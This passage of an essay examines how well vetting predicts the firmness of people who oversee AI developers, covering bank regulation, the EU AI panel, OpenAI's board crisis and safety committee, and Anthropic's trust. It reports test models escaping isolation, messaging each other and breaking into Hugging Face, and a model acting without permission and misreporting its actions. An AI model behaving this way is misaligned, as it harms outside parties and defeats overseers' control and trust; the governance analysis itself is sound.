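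Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, thinks the defenders of traits won this argument. He points out that correlations of 0.30 to 0.40 are also about the size of the effects in famous experiments on the power of situations, including Milgram's. When many influences matter, no single one can have a very high correlation. He adds that correlations of this size can predict yes-or-no outcomes correctly 65% to 70% of the time. That figure assumes the trait is also yes-or-no. With bell curves, as before, it is 60% to 63%. Personality also predicts important life outcomes.

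Another defence came from the psychologist Seymour Epstein, who showed in 1979 that averaging over many occasions makes many kinds of behaviour look more consistent, as it does with justices' votes. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, distinguish acting alike at different times from doing so in different situations. Averaging can reveal both, but ten years of calm meetings are all one kind of situation, so averaging over them can only show consistency over time.

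Even within one kind of situation, a long record is a limited guide to a single decision. Suppose any two decisions by the same person correlate at 0.15. Her average over ten decisions then correlates with the next one at

√10 × 0.15 / √(1 + 9 × 0.15) ≈ 0.31

and even an endless record could only raise this to √0.15, or about 0.39, because her next decision would still depend partly on luck.

An appointer could instead look for something narrower than "firmness", such as a candidate's willingness to contradict her boss. Funder agrees that a predictor works better the more closely it resembles the behaviour it is meant to predict, though he complains that narrow traits explain very little. That needn't bother an appointer, who only wants a good forecast, but such patterns are also less reliable than general traits. Funder cites a study in which people's average behaviour had a stability of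 about 0.80, while the particular ways they varied from one situation to another had a stability of only about 0.30. An appointer who has seen a candidate stand up to one boss should still want to know how the candidate behaved with others.

### Britain's rules for senior bankers

Some governments require vetting by law. After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that top bankers could escape blame by saying they hadn't known about a problem or that everybody had made the decision together. Britain responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial companies since 2019.

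Before a bank appoints a chief executive or risk committee chair, it has to decide whether the candidate is "fit and proper". It considers her honesty, integrity and reputation, her competence and her financial soundness. It checks for a criminal record and asks for references from her employers of the past six years. If those employers are also covered by the regime, they have to disclose any breach of the conduct rules that led to discipline, and any finding that she was unfit. They also have to correct the reference if they later discover something that would have changed it.

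The bank then sends the regulators an application with a statement of what she will be responsible for. They can interview her and refuse to approve her. Less senior employees who could still do serious harm don't need the regulators' approval, but the bank has to certify every year that they are fit for their jobs.

If the bank later breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, the regulators can punish her personally, provided they show that she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018, and many couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure the bank's main supplier was ready. A similar rule for AI developers would give the person who approves a release a reason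 to insist on proper tests, even if she isn't especially firm.

References are probably the most useful part of vetting. Without them, a company can let somebody go quietly and leave the next employer to find out why. But a candidate who stands firm under pressure is most likely to have annoyed the people who give the references. Bocchiaro and colleagues cite research that found at least half of whistleblowers lose their jobs. An appointer who treats every dismissal as a warning sign may reject someone who did the right thing under pressure, so she should find out what the dispute was about.

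The checks also can't show how a respectable person will use power. Jes Staley had passed the regulators' checks before he became chief executive of Barclays. In 2016 he tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising somebody the bank had hired. The regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018, and he kept his job.

Nobody has good evidence of how much the regime has changed behaviour. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated it in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the effect on individuals' behaviour was positive, but the firms were describing themselves to their own regulator, and there was no comparable group of banks outside the regime. In July 2025 the British government proposed loosening the rules, aiming to halve the burden on companies. Fewer appointments would need approval in advance, and more flexible rules written by the regulators would replace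 the certification rules in the law.

### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union has vetting rules specifically for people who help oversee AI developers. Its AI Act provides for a panel of independent experts on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete EU-wide risk, it can send the office a formal alert. The Commission can then investigate and, if necessary, restrict the model, but the panel can't do so itself.

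The Commission invited experts to apply between June and September 2025. It was looking for up to 60 people to serve renewable two-year terms. The Act requires it to choose people who have up-to-date expertise, can work carefully and objectively, and are independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Members must publicly declare any interests and may not take instructions from anyone. The AI Office must manage any conflicts of interest.

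These rules should catch a candidate who works for a developer or owns a large stake in one. They are stricter than CAISI's arrangement with Paul Christiano, since an EU panel member who sat on the OpenAI Foundation's board could hardly claim to be independent of every provider. Publishing the declarations also lets journalists and rival companies look for interests that an expert left out.

But an expert who has to declare her interests may not count a job she hopes to get. The patent examiners who favoured their future employers could have filled in a declaration form truthfully. The rules also reveal little about which way an expert leans on AI risk, since someone who thinks the dangers are imaginary can be as independent of the companies as someone who expects a catastrophe.

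The rules also include no test of whether an expert would send an alert that the Commission didn't want, for example during trade talks with the United States. The Commission chooses the experts and decides whether to reappoint them. But most of them probably have other jobs, so they would lose much less by annoying the Commission than the head of CAISI would by annoying the White House.

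## OpenAI's directors and safety committee under pressure, 2023 to 2026

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, voted to dismiss Sam Altman. The other two, Altman himself and the chair, Greg Brockman, had no part in the decision. The dismissal set off the most severe pressure that overseers of an AI developer are known to have faced, and within four days the four directors had responded in three different ways. Their careers and opinions before the vote are well known, so we can ask how much of this conduct an appointer could have predicted.

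### The four directors before the vote

Toner directed strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies AI and national security. She had earlier worked for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that promised OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board. Toner joined the board in 2021, the year he left, and Altman welcomed her emphasis on safety. In October 2023 she and two colleagues published a paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. Altman complained to her about it. Toner later said he then misled other directors to try to get her off the board.

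McCauley, who joined in 2018, was a technology entrepreneur who had worked in robotics and did research for the RAND Corporation. Like Toner, she had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider advanced AI a serious danger. In 2017 she signed the Asilomar principles, a list of commitments to safe and beneficial AI. Sutskever and Altman signed them too, so someone choosing directors couldn't have learned much from her signature.

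Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist. From July 2023 he also helped lead a team trying to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. He was the only OpenAI employee among the four, and he owned shares. He was close to Brockman and had officiated at his wedding.

D'Angelo had been Facebook's chief technology officer and ran Quora, a question-and-answer website. When he joined OpenAI's board in 2018, he said that work on general AI, with safety in mind, was important and underappreciated. By 2023 Quora also ran Poe, an app that gives users access to several companies' chatbots, including OpenAI's, so Quora was a customer of the company he oversaw.

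Someone forecasting a vote against Altman from these facts might have expected Toner and McCauley to support it, been unsure about Sutskever, and expected D'Angelo to side with a fellow chief executive. That forecast would have been wrong about D'Angelo and probably also about the subject of the dispute. Toner's published opinions suggested that she would clash with Altman over releasing a model, but the directors said they dismissed him over concerns about his honesty.

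### How the vote came about

In October 2025, Sutskever gave sworn pretrial testimony in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. He said he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. At the independent directors' request, he had written them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

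He had waited to act until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. Three directors left during 2023, and the board didn't replace them. At the start of the year, four votes out of nine would have failed, but by November four out of six were enough, a change that studying the directors' characters would not have revealed.

The vote is weaker evidence of the directors' firmness than it seems, because they didn't foresee how serious the consequences would be. The law firm WilmerHale, which later reviewed the dismissal, concluded that they hadn't expected it to destabilise the company. They did expect some resistance, and Toner has said they kept their plans secret because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them. But nearly the whole staff then threatened to leave, which was quite different from the resistance they had planned for.

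### What each director did next

More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many employees also had money at stake because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

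Sutskever was the first to reverse his position. On 20 November he signed the employees' letter, which demanded his own resignation from the board, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted taking part in the dismissal. D'Angelo negotiated with Altman over the terms of Altman's return and was the only one of the four to keep his seat.

Toner and McCauley held out longest. When executives warned that the company might collapse, Toner replied that letting this happen could be consistent with its mission, according to Sutskever's deposition. She and McCauley agreed to resign in a deal that brought Altman back as chief executive but kept him and Brockman off the board at first. The deal also provided for an independent investigation.

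| Director | Joined the board | What the director could lose | What the director did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner | 2021, under Altman as chief executive | Board seat, reputation | Held out, then resigned as part of the deal |
| McCauley | 2018, before he was chief executive | Board seat, reputation | Held out, then resigned as part of the deal |
| D'Angelo | 2018, before he was chief executive | Board seat, reputation, goodwill of a supplier | Negotiated Altman's return and stayed |
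| Sutskever | As a co-founder, before Altman was chief executive | Board seat, job, shares, friendships at work | Reversed himself within three days |

Toner and McCauley, the two directors with the least to lose, held out the longest, and the director with the most to lose changed sides first. This fits the evidence on regulators and judges that an overseer's situation matters a great deal. But Toner and McCauley also had similar views on AI risk and moved in similar circles, so their convictions could explain the pattern too. Four people are too few to separate the two explanations.

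The date of appointment was a good predictor in the study of co-opted boards, but it would have failed here. Of the four, only Toner joined after Altman became chief executive, so Coles and colleagues would have counted only her as co-opted.

It's also debatable which of the four acted well. If their mandate was to protect the mission from an untrustworthy chief executive, Sutskever should have held firm. But he may have reversed his position because he concluded that the dismissal was about to destroy the organisation whose mission he was supposed to protect. In his deposition he called the process rushed and the board inexperienced, and said he had learned how important first-hand knowledge was, since he had relied heavily on what Murati told him. D'Angelo's conduct is also hard to judge. He may have stayed to protect the investigation or his own position, and the compromise he helped negotiate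 served both.

### The directors' account and the company's

In its 2023 announcement, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Toner, one of the directors, said in a 2024 interview that the board learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In her testimony for Musk v. Altman, as reported by Courthouse News, McCauley said that "smaller interactions" over her years on the board had made her doubt whether she could trust him. According to Piedmont Exedra, she also described a "toxic culture" in which others were copying his dishonesty, and said that just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise, doubts were growing about whether the nonprofit's board was really overseeing the business.

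The company's account rests mainly on a review by WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024, but not the evidence. According to the summary, the reviewers attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They criticised the directors for moving quickly, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to answer.

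Toner and McCauley responded that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". Their account can be reconciled with the summary. A board can lose trust in a chief executive without objecting to any particular product, and still think this matters for safety because it depends on him for information. If Toner is right about the safety processes, the directors would have had trouble knowing whether a product was safe.

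The two sides also disagreed about OpenAI's for-profit structure. Toner testified that OpenAI gave safety less priority once it had a for-profit company. Altman responded that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He told the court that OpenAI had created an "extremely large charity" through hard work, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. But the jurors were deciding Musk's claims, so their verdict doesn't settle whether the directors had good reason to dismiss Altman.

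The events of November 2023 are therefore an imperfect test of how overseers handle dangerous models. Nobody asked the four directors to approve a release they thought unsafe. But they and everyone who has joined the board since learned that a board may be unable to use its legal power to dismiss the chief executive if the staff and investors prefer him to the board.

### The replacement board

In Hermalin and Weisbach's model of boards, a chief executive who seems irreplaceable gets weaker oversight. Altman probably seemed more irreplaceable in the week of 20 November 2023 than at any time before, while he was negotiating with the outgoing directors over their replacements. They agreed on an initial board of three: D'Angelo, Bret Taylor as chair, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary and former president of Harvard.

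Taylor had an unusually relevant track record. He chaired Twitter's board in 2022, when Musk tried to back out of buying the company for $44 billion and the board sued to make him complete the purchase. Taylor held firm against a rich and hostile opponent, but he did so to secure a good price for Twitter's shareholders, which is weak evidence of whether he would resist shareholders for the sake of safety.

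Taylor and Summers supervised WilmerHale's review, although they owed their seats to the deal that had brought Altman back. They had not been involved in the original dispute, and an outside firm did the work, so the conclusion that Altman could stay may well have been fair. It was also the easiest conclusion for them, because if the reviewers had concluded that he had to go, the two would have faced the same revolt as their predecessors.

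Altman returned to the board in March 2024, when OpenAI published the summary. Three other directors joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of Instacart. Simo later became an OpenAI executive. The board later added Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command; Zico Kolter, a computer scientist; and Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run the banks Nubank and BNY, joined in July 2026.

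The Foundation's board has eleven members, including Paul Christiano, who joined in September. Of the ten besides Altman, only D'Angelo joined before Altman became chief executive. By the measure Coles and colleagues used, 90% of Altman's overseers are co-opted, far above the average for large American companies. Toner's case suggests that the measure is crude here.

### Larry Summers's resignation

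Summers resigned from OpenAI's board on 19 November 2025, a week after a congressional committee released emails between him and the financier Jeffrey Epstein. They had corresponded until 2019, more than ten years after Epstein was convicted of sex offences, and Summers had asked him for personal advice. Summers said he was deeply ashamed. Nobody has suggested that the relationship affected his decisions at OpenAI.

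The emails were not public when Summers joined, so an ordinary background check wouldn't have found them. But the relationship was easy to find, because The Wall Street Journal had reported in spring 2023, about half a year before his appointment, that he had met Epstein repeatedly after the conviction and had sought Epstein's help in raising money for a project run by Summers's wife. Whoever appointed him could have asked what else there was to know about the relationship.

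OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone did. The people choosing the board had only a few days and needed names that would reassure staff, investors and governments. Summers's reputation made him useful for that, and it may also have made probing questions seem unnecessary or rude. Someone choosing directors in a hurry would do better to appoint them temporarily and finish the vetting afterwards. OpenAI was already calling this board "initial", so temporary appointments would have suited it.

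His case is weak evidence of how well vetting predicts conduct under pressure. OpenAI lost an experienced director when he resigned over his past, and we still don't know how he would have voted on a model that worried him. But his case shows that a conventional check can miss a serious problem even in one of the most thoroughly documented careers in public life.

### Two delays and no pushback

In September 2024, OpenAI's safety committee became an independent committee of the board, according to the company's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), and Altman left it. Kolter became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. One of the committee's first jobs was to review the safety evaluations of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

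Kolter's record suggested that he was competent and at least somewhat willing to embarrass AI developers. He heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, and in 2023 he and three colleagues published an automated way to get past the safeguards of chatbots, including ChatGPT. He also had friendly links with OpenAI. O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that Kolter knew the founders well enough to attend its launch party in 2015.

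O'Brien asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, and Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. When he had to answer under oath six months later, he testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, according to the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics of OpenAI's restructuring. Many other times, he said, the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model, and nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

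This is the best public evidence that the committee has an effect. The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach similarly found, from the minutes of Israeli boards, that the boards influenced many proposals without rejecting them.

It's much harder to say whether the delays show that the committee's members were firm. If nobody objected, the members may have risked nothing by asking for them. Perhaps the safety staff already wanted more time, or the delays lasted only a few days and no rival was about to launch anything. Executives could also have avoided conflict by bringing the committee only models they expected it to accept.

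A more favourable explanation is that executives may have kept quiet because they knew the committee would insist and had the power to do so. Two state attorneys general were reviewing OpenAI's restructuring for much of this period, and a public quarrel with the safety committee would have been very awkward. Effective overseers may rarely face open resistance because executives expect it to fail.

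These explanations support very different conclusions about the committee. Under the illustrative figures used earlier for firm and pliable overseers, an observer who starts with a 30% chance that the committee is firm should raise it to 87% after two good decisions under real pressure, but only to 32% after two in calm conditions. If each delay had an even chance of having happened under pressure, the observer should end up at about 52%.

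It would help a lot to know which models the committee delayed and for how long, who first suggested waiting, and how much the company expected to lose. The total number of reviews also matters, because two delays in ten reviews would suggest a demanding committee, while two in a hundred would be closer to the refusal rate on an ordinary board. Kolter testified as a serving director in a case against his own organisation, so he had a reason to describe its oversight favourably, but also a strong legal reason to be accurate.

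### The July 2026 incident as a test of oversight

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had taken about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

According to Not For Private Gain, employees had noticed in May that supposedly isolated AI agents were leaving each other messages. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The coalition could not establish whether the SSC knew about any of this. If the committee didn't know, it could not have acted, however firm its members were, and the failure was in how information reached it. If it knew and let the tests continue, that would be evidence about its judgement.

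OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the investigation. That is a natural job for a safety committee, but the members may have to judge whether they should have asked more questions in May and June.

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do this work. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Kolter confirmed at the trial that the Foundation had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier, and the hires OpenAI had announced worked mainly on grants and general operations. Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to describe oversight. Even so, the description is odd coming from the chair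 of both boards, since a committee of the nonprofit can halt the company's releases.

One of the coalition's members, Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode, had told O'Brien in November 2025 that Kolter seemed a good choice and that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Ten months later he objected to the apparent lack of people working for Kolter, not to Kolter himself. A committee without staff has to rely on the company for both the evidence and the explanation of it, which limits competent members almost as much as incompetent ones.

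The coalition also complained about business ties, counting six of the ten directors then on the Foundation's board as having commercial links to OpenAI or its market. OpenAI profiles Vélez's and Vince's banks on its website as customers, Taylor's company Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's Poe is a major customer. The company's board decides for itself whether such ties compromise a director's independence.

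Being a customer is a fairly weak reason to expect leniency, because a bank can buy models from somebody else and has good reasons to want the ones it buys to behave well. Owning part of a supplier is more worrying. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard published a year after the restructuring, D'Angelo has a personal stake in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring agreement. Altman and Brockman have stakes in it too. D'Angelo, whom OpenAI named to the safety committee in 2024, could lose money if OpenAI slowed down and needed fewer chips. An appointer should ask him to recuse himself from decisions about Cerebras, but his interest in the company would be much harder to separate from a decision about the pace of new models.

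OpenAI has answered its critics mainly by describing technical changes. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, says the company now trains frontier models without live internet access, monitors them far more widely and requires a safety review before each new stage. When California's attorney general sued over the incident the same month, a spokesman told CBS News that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what had happened. He added that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major AI developer had found (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Better technical controls would make the committee's job easier, but they don't address who works for it.

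OpenAI has also promised to report at least once a year on progress towards its mission. The first report was due around the end of October 2026, and OpenAI had not published one when the coalition Not For Private Gain checked in September. The coalition asked OpenAI to explain in the report when the SSC had used its powers, what resources the committee had and how it learned of incidents. So far, Kolter's few sentences in court are the most specific evidence of what the committee has done.

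### What to expect from Paul Christiano

The Foundation appointed Christiano on 9 September 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident. Kolter had been the only nonprofit director without a seat on the company's board, and the restructuring agreement required a second by late October. *OpenAI Report Card* dismissed the appointment as the bare minimum. But OpenAI could have met the requirement with almost anybody, and it chose someone who had publicly predicted catastrophe for years.

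Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He called these figures rough statements of belief. They imply a risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years if no such loss occurs in the first. He worries that AI systems may soon automate AI research and improve very quickly, while developers still train them in ways that could lead them to seek power and hide what they are doing.

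Christiano already held these opinions in 2023, when he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and had no seat at OpenAI to gain. An appointer can therefore be fairly confident that he didn't adopt them to get the job, which makes them more useful for predicting his conduct. He also doesn't seem to share Arthur Burns's doubt that refusing would achieve anything. He thinks an acceptable level of risk would require governments to coordinate, but he also wrote that developers can do a lot on their own, including slowing down when necessary.

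He has worked with AI developers for most of his career, and a team at his Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. His record therefore suggests that he would set conditions for a release and approve it once OpenAI met them, rather than try to block every model. In Rogoff's terms, he would put a large but finite weight on safety.

His record contains much less evidence of how he behaves when he has something to lose by refusing. He left OpenAI in 2021, but people leave jobs for many reasons, and he has not publicly described a confrontation. He also has only one vote, and if the committee's other four members are the same as in 2024, he needs two of them to agree with him. Milgram's volunteers found it far easier to refuse when two others had refused first, so he could matter most by making it easier for Kolter or another member to object.

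Nineteen days after his appointment, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, the model had sometimes continued without asking permission and given inaccurate accounts of what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, so holding it back probably hurt the company somewhat.

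Christiano's record would lead us to expect this kind of decision, but it would be a mistake to credit him with it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the public explanation, citing problems that the company's own safety team had found. In November OpenAI wrote only that such decisions "may be" reviewed with an internal advisory group and overseen by the SSC, so the committee's role in this one is unclear. If the executives had already decided to hold the model back, the committee faced no pressure.

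Later decisions will be more informative if observers write down what they expect before they know the result:

| Decision | What Christiano's record predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A model shows signs of evading control shortly before OpenAI sells shares to the public | He votes to delay it until OpenAI has stronger evidence | He votes to release it on the executives' assurance |
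| OpenAI wants to resume training after another escape | He asks for outside evidence that the repair works | He accepts the company's own account |
| OpenAI is ready to let AI systems do nearly all its research | He asks for a slower pace or strict conditions | He agrees although the alignment problems he described remain unsolved |
| The committee decides what to publish about its work | He argues for disclosing at least its delays and the reasons for them | Its work stays as confidential as it was in 2025, and he defends that |

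OpenAI's finance chief told employees that it would be a public company in 2027 or earlier, and a delay in the weeks before the share sale might cost investors billions of dollars. If Christiano resigned over a decision about such a delay and explained why, that would be good evidence of his firmness, but the committee would lose his vote.

To judge him on most of the decisions in the table, outsiders would need to know how he voted. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Kolter kept the committee's delays confidential until a court asked about them, so the last row of the table may be the first test that anyone outside OpenAI can check.

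## Trustees, advisory boards and safety staff at AI companies

Christiano's committee can at least require OpenAI to wait, but many other people who check AI developers can only give advice, choose the people who decide, or leave. Their conduct is harder to judge, because an adviser who argued hard and lost can look the same to outsiders as one who never argued.

### Google's council of eight

In March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on the ethics of AI. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) listed eight members and four meetings planned for that year, on subjects such as facial recognition. The members included a philosopher, a mathematician, an economist who studied privacy and a former deputy secretary of state. Two others were Dyan Gibbens, whose company developed autonomous systems for the defence industry,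 and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before its first meeting.

Most of the controversy was about James, whose think tank opposed limits on carbon emissions and had argued against protecting LGBTQ rights. Within a week, 855 Google employees and 143 other people had signed a letter against her appointment, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). Alessandro Acquisti, the privacy economist, had already withdrawn, saying the council was not the right forum for him.

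Google could have learned James's opinions in a few minutes, and may have chosen her because of them. MIT Technology Review suggested that the company wanted to appease critics on the right, and noted that its chief executive met President Trump at about the time of the announcement. If so, Google knew what James thought but misjudged how its own staff would react. The Commerce Department seems to have made a similar mistake when it chose Collin Burns without considering how the White House would react.

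Choosing members for political balance can help because people are more likely to accept advice from a group that includes someone like them. But it works only if each side accepts that the other belongs there, and many of Google's employees did not. Balance is also weak evidence of competence, and James was a specialist in public policy rather than AI.

We can't learn from this episode how firm the members were. Only Acquisti, who left before doing any work, had to decide anything. All the pressure fell on Google, which gave in quickly. The advisers had no protection against removal, since Google could dismiss them by editing a blog post.

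### Axon's experts and the Taser drone

Axon, which makes Tasers and most American police body cameras, chose its AI ethics board for expertise in technology, policing and privacy. For several years it often took the board's advice. It kept facial recognition out of its products and withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022).

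In spring 2022 Axon's AI ethics board considered a small trial of a drone armed with a Taser, for situations in which a police officer might otherwise fire a gun. It voted 8–4 against the trial, but worked out what controls it would want if Axon went ahead anyway. Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Board members pleaded with the company to hold back, but on 2 June it announced a far larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and link them to cameras streaming live video. Nine board members resigned four days after the announcement.

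Axon halted the project the same day. *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (Balsamo, 2022) quoted the chief executive, Rick Smith, as saying that he had meant to start a conversation. Smith thought it unfortunate that the members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. Barry Friedman, a law professor on the board, replied that Axon couldn't have built anything for a couple of years, so it had no reason to bypass the board.

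The resignations achieved what the vote had not, probably because they were public and nine people left together. Like the dissents of Chinese directors, they alerted people outside the company. Each member had fairly little to lose, since the posts were part-time and most members had careers elsewhere. But they gave up early knowledge of Axon's plans, which they had valued because it let them warn the public.

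Resignations can also remove a board's dissenters. If all eight members who had voted against the armed drone trial were among the nine who resigned, a board with a two-thirds majority against the trial was left with only members who had supported it or not voted. At least one of the nine must also have supported the trial or not voted, and presumably objected to how Axon had treated the board or to the larger plan.

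Axon's earlier willingness to listen to its board was a poor predictor of what it would do after Uvalde. Facial recognition was unreliable and unpopular in 2019, and larger technology companies were also backing away from selling it to police, so Axon may have given up little by taking the board's advice. In December 2025 Axon began testing facial recognition on police cameras in the Canadian city of Edmonton, with a watch list of about 7,000 people, Sentinel Colorado reported. Smith said the technology had become much more accurate and called the trial early-stage research. Friedman wanted Axon to publish its evidence, but by then he could only ask through the press.

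### The changing membership of Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's trustees elect a majority of the company's directors. The company chose the first five trustees for their expertise in AI safety, national security and social enterprise, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported that at least two of them had links to effective altruism.

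| Trustee | Background | Served | Reason given for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute | 2023 | Possible conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | 2023 to April 2024 | Joined the US government's AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of a development nonprofit | 2023 to January 2026 | End of term |
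| Zach Robinson | Head of effective altruism organisations | 2023 to January 2026 | End of term |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Global health | Since 2023 | |
| Richard Fontaine | Foreign policy and national security | Since June 2025 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs | January 2026 until later that year | Became an Anthropic executive |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics and central banking | Since July 2026 | |
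| Christopher Stubbs | Physics | Since October 2026 | |

The trust has not had all five members since Matheny left in December 2023, and it had three for more than a year after Christiano left.

Bahl and Robinson both praised Anthropic's leaders when they left. In Anthropic's announcement (2026), Robinson wrote that the company remained "in the hands of leaders who care deeply about its mission". Their praise is some evidence that they didn't leave in anger, but companies rarely include complaints in their own announcements.

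Anthropic justifies the newer trustees' appointments by arguing that AI will affect economies and international security as well as computers. It said Bernanke would help with its research on how AI is changing the economy. Shah praised the independence and judgement Bernanke showed in the 2008 financial crisis and called them the standard the trust looks for.

Bernanke's record is unusually informative because he made many of his decisions as chair of the Federal Reserve under heavy criticism. He backed financial-firm rescues that much of the public hated, and thirty senators voted against his second term in 2010, more than had ever opposed a Fed chair. He is also late in his career and unlikely to need a job from an AI developer. But presidents of both parties supported him, and most large banks wanted the rescues. An Anthropic trustee may have to oppose the company that consulted on her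 appointment to benefit people who can't thank her.

His record also raises a concern about competence. In March 2007 he told Congress that the trouble in risky mortgages seemed likely to be contained, which was badly wrong, though he responded energetically once the crisis was obvious. The trustees may need to act on a dangerous AI model while the evidence is as ambiguous as it was in early 2007.

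Critics mostly point out that the trust has had no alignment specialist since Christiano left. Trustees who aren't specialists can pay experts to examine a model, but they need to know enough to suspect that something is wrong. They aren't necessarily complacent about the risk, either. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, pointed out that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. People can recommend a book without accepting its conclusion, but an appointer who wanted to know his views on the risk would have had good reason to ask him about it.

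### Whether the trustees could win a fight

Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that the trustees' characters might hardly matter, because a supermajority of stockholders could override them. Anthropic hadn't published the trust agreement or how large that supermajority had to be. Stockholders might never need to use this power, because trustees who knew about it could avoid upsetting them. He also thought Anthropic would have published the terms if they made the trust look strong. He suggested that an independent auditor could read the agreement if the company wouldn't release it.

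Anthropic had already said that the required supermajority would rise as the trustees gained power. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, then told TIME that Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so they wouldn't count towards a supermajority. This was a good answer to the fear that two big investors could abolish the trust, but it didn't identify who held the votes.

Stein-Perlman next obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* he reported that the voting thresholds were the only news of moderate importance in it and that his concerns still stood in some form. He found it slightly reassuring that the charter contained nothing worse.

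If Mowshowitz correctly reads the new arrangement that followed the 2026 share sale, the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. Investors were the main worry in 2024, but the founders include the chief executive, whom the trustees might one day need to restrain. The founders may well care about safety more than most shareholders would, as Anthropic's defenders could reply, but the public would then be relying on the founders' firmness rather than the trustees'.

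So far, the trustees' most visible decisions have been their choices of directors. They chose Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings and Vas Narasimhan, who have all led large companies. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, so he is used to companies having to wait for regulators. None of the three is known for work on AI safety.

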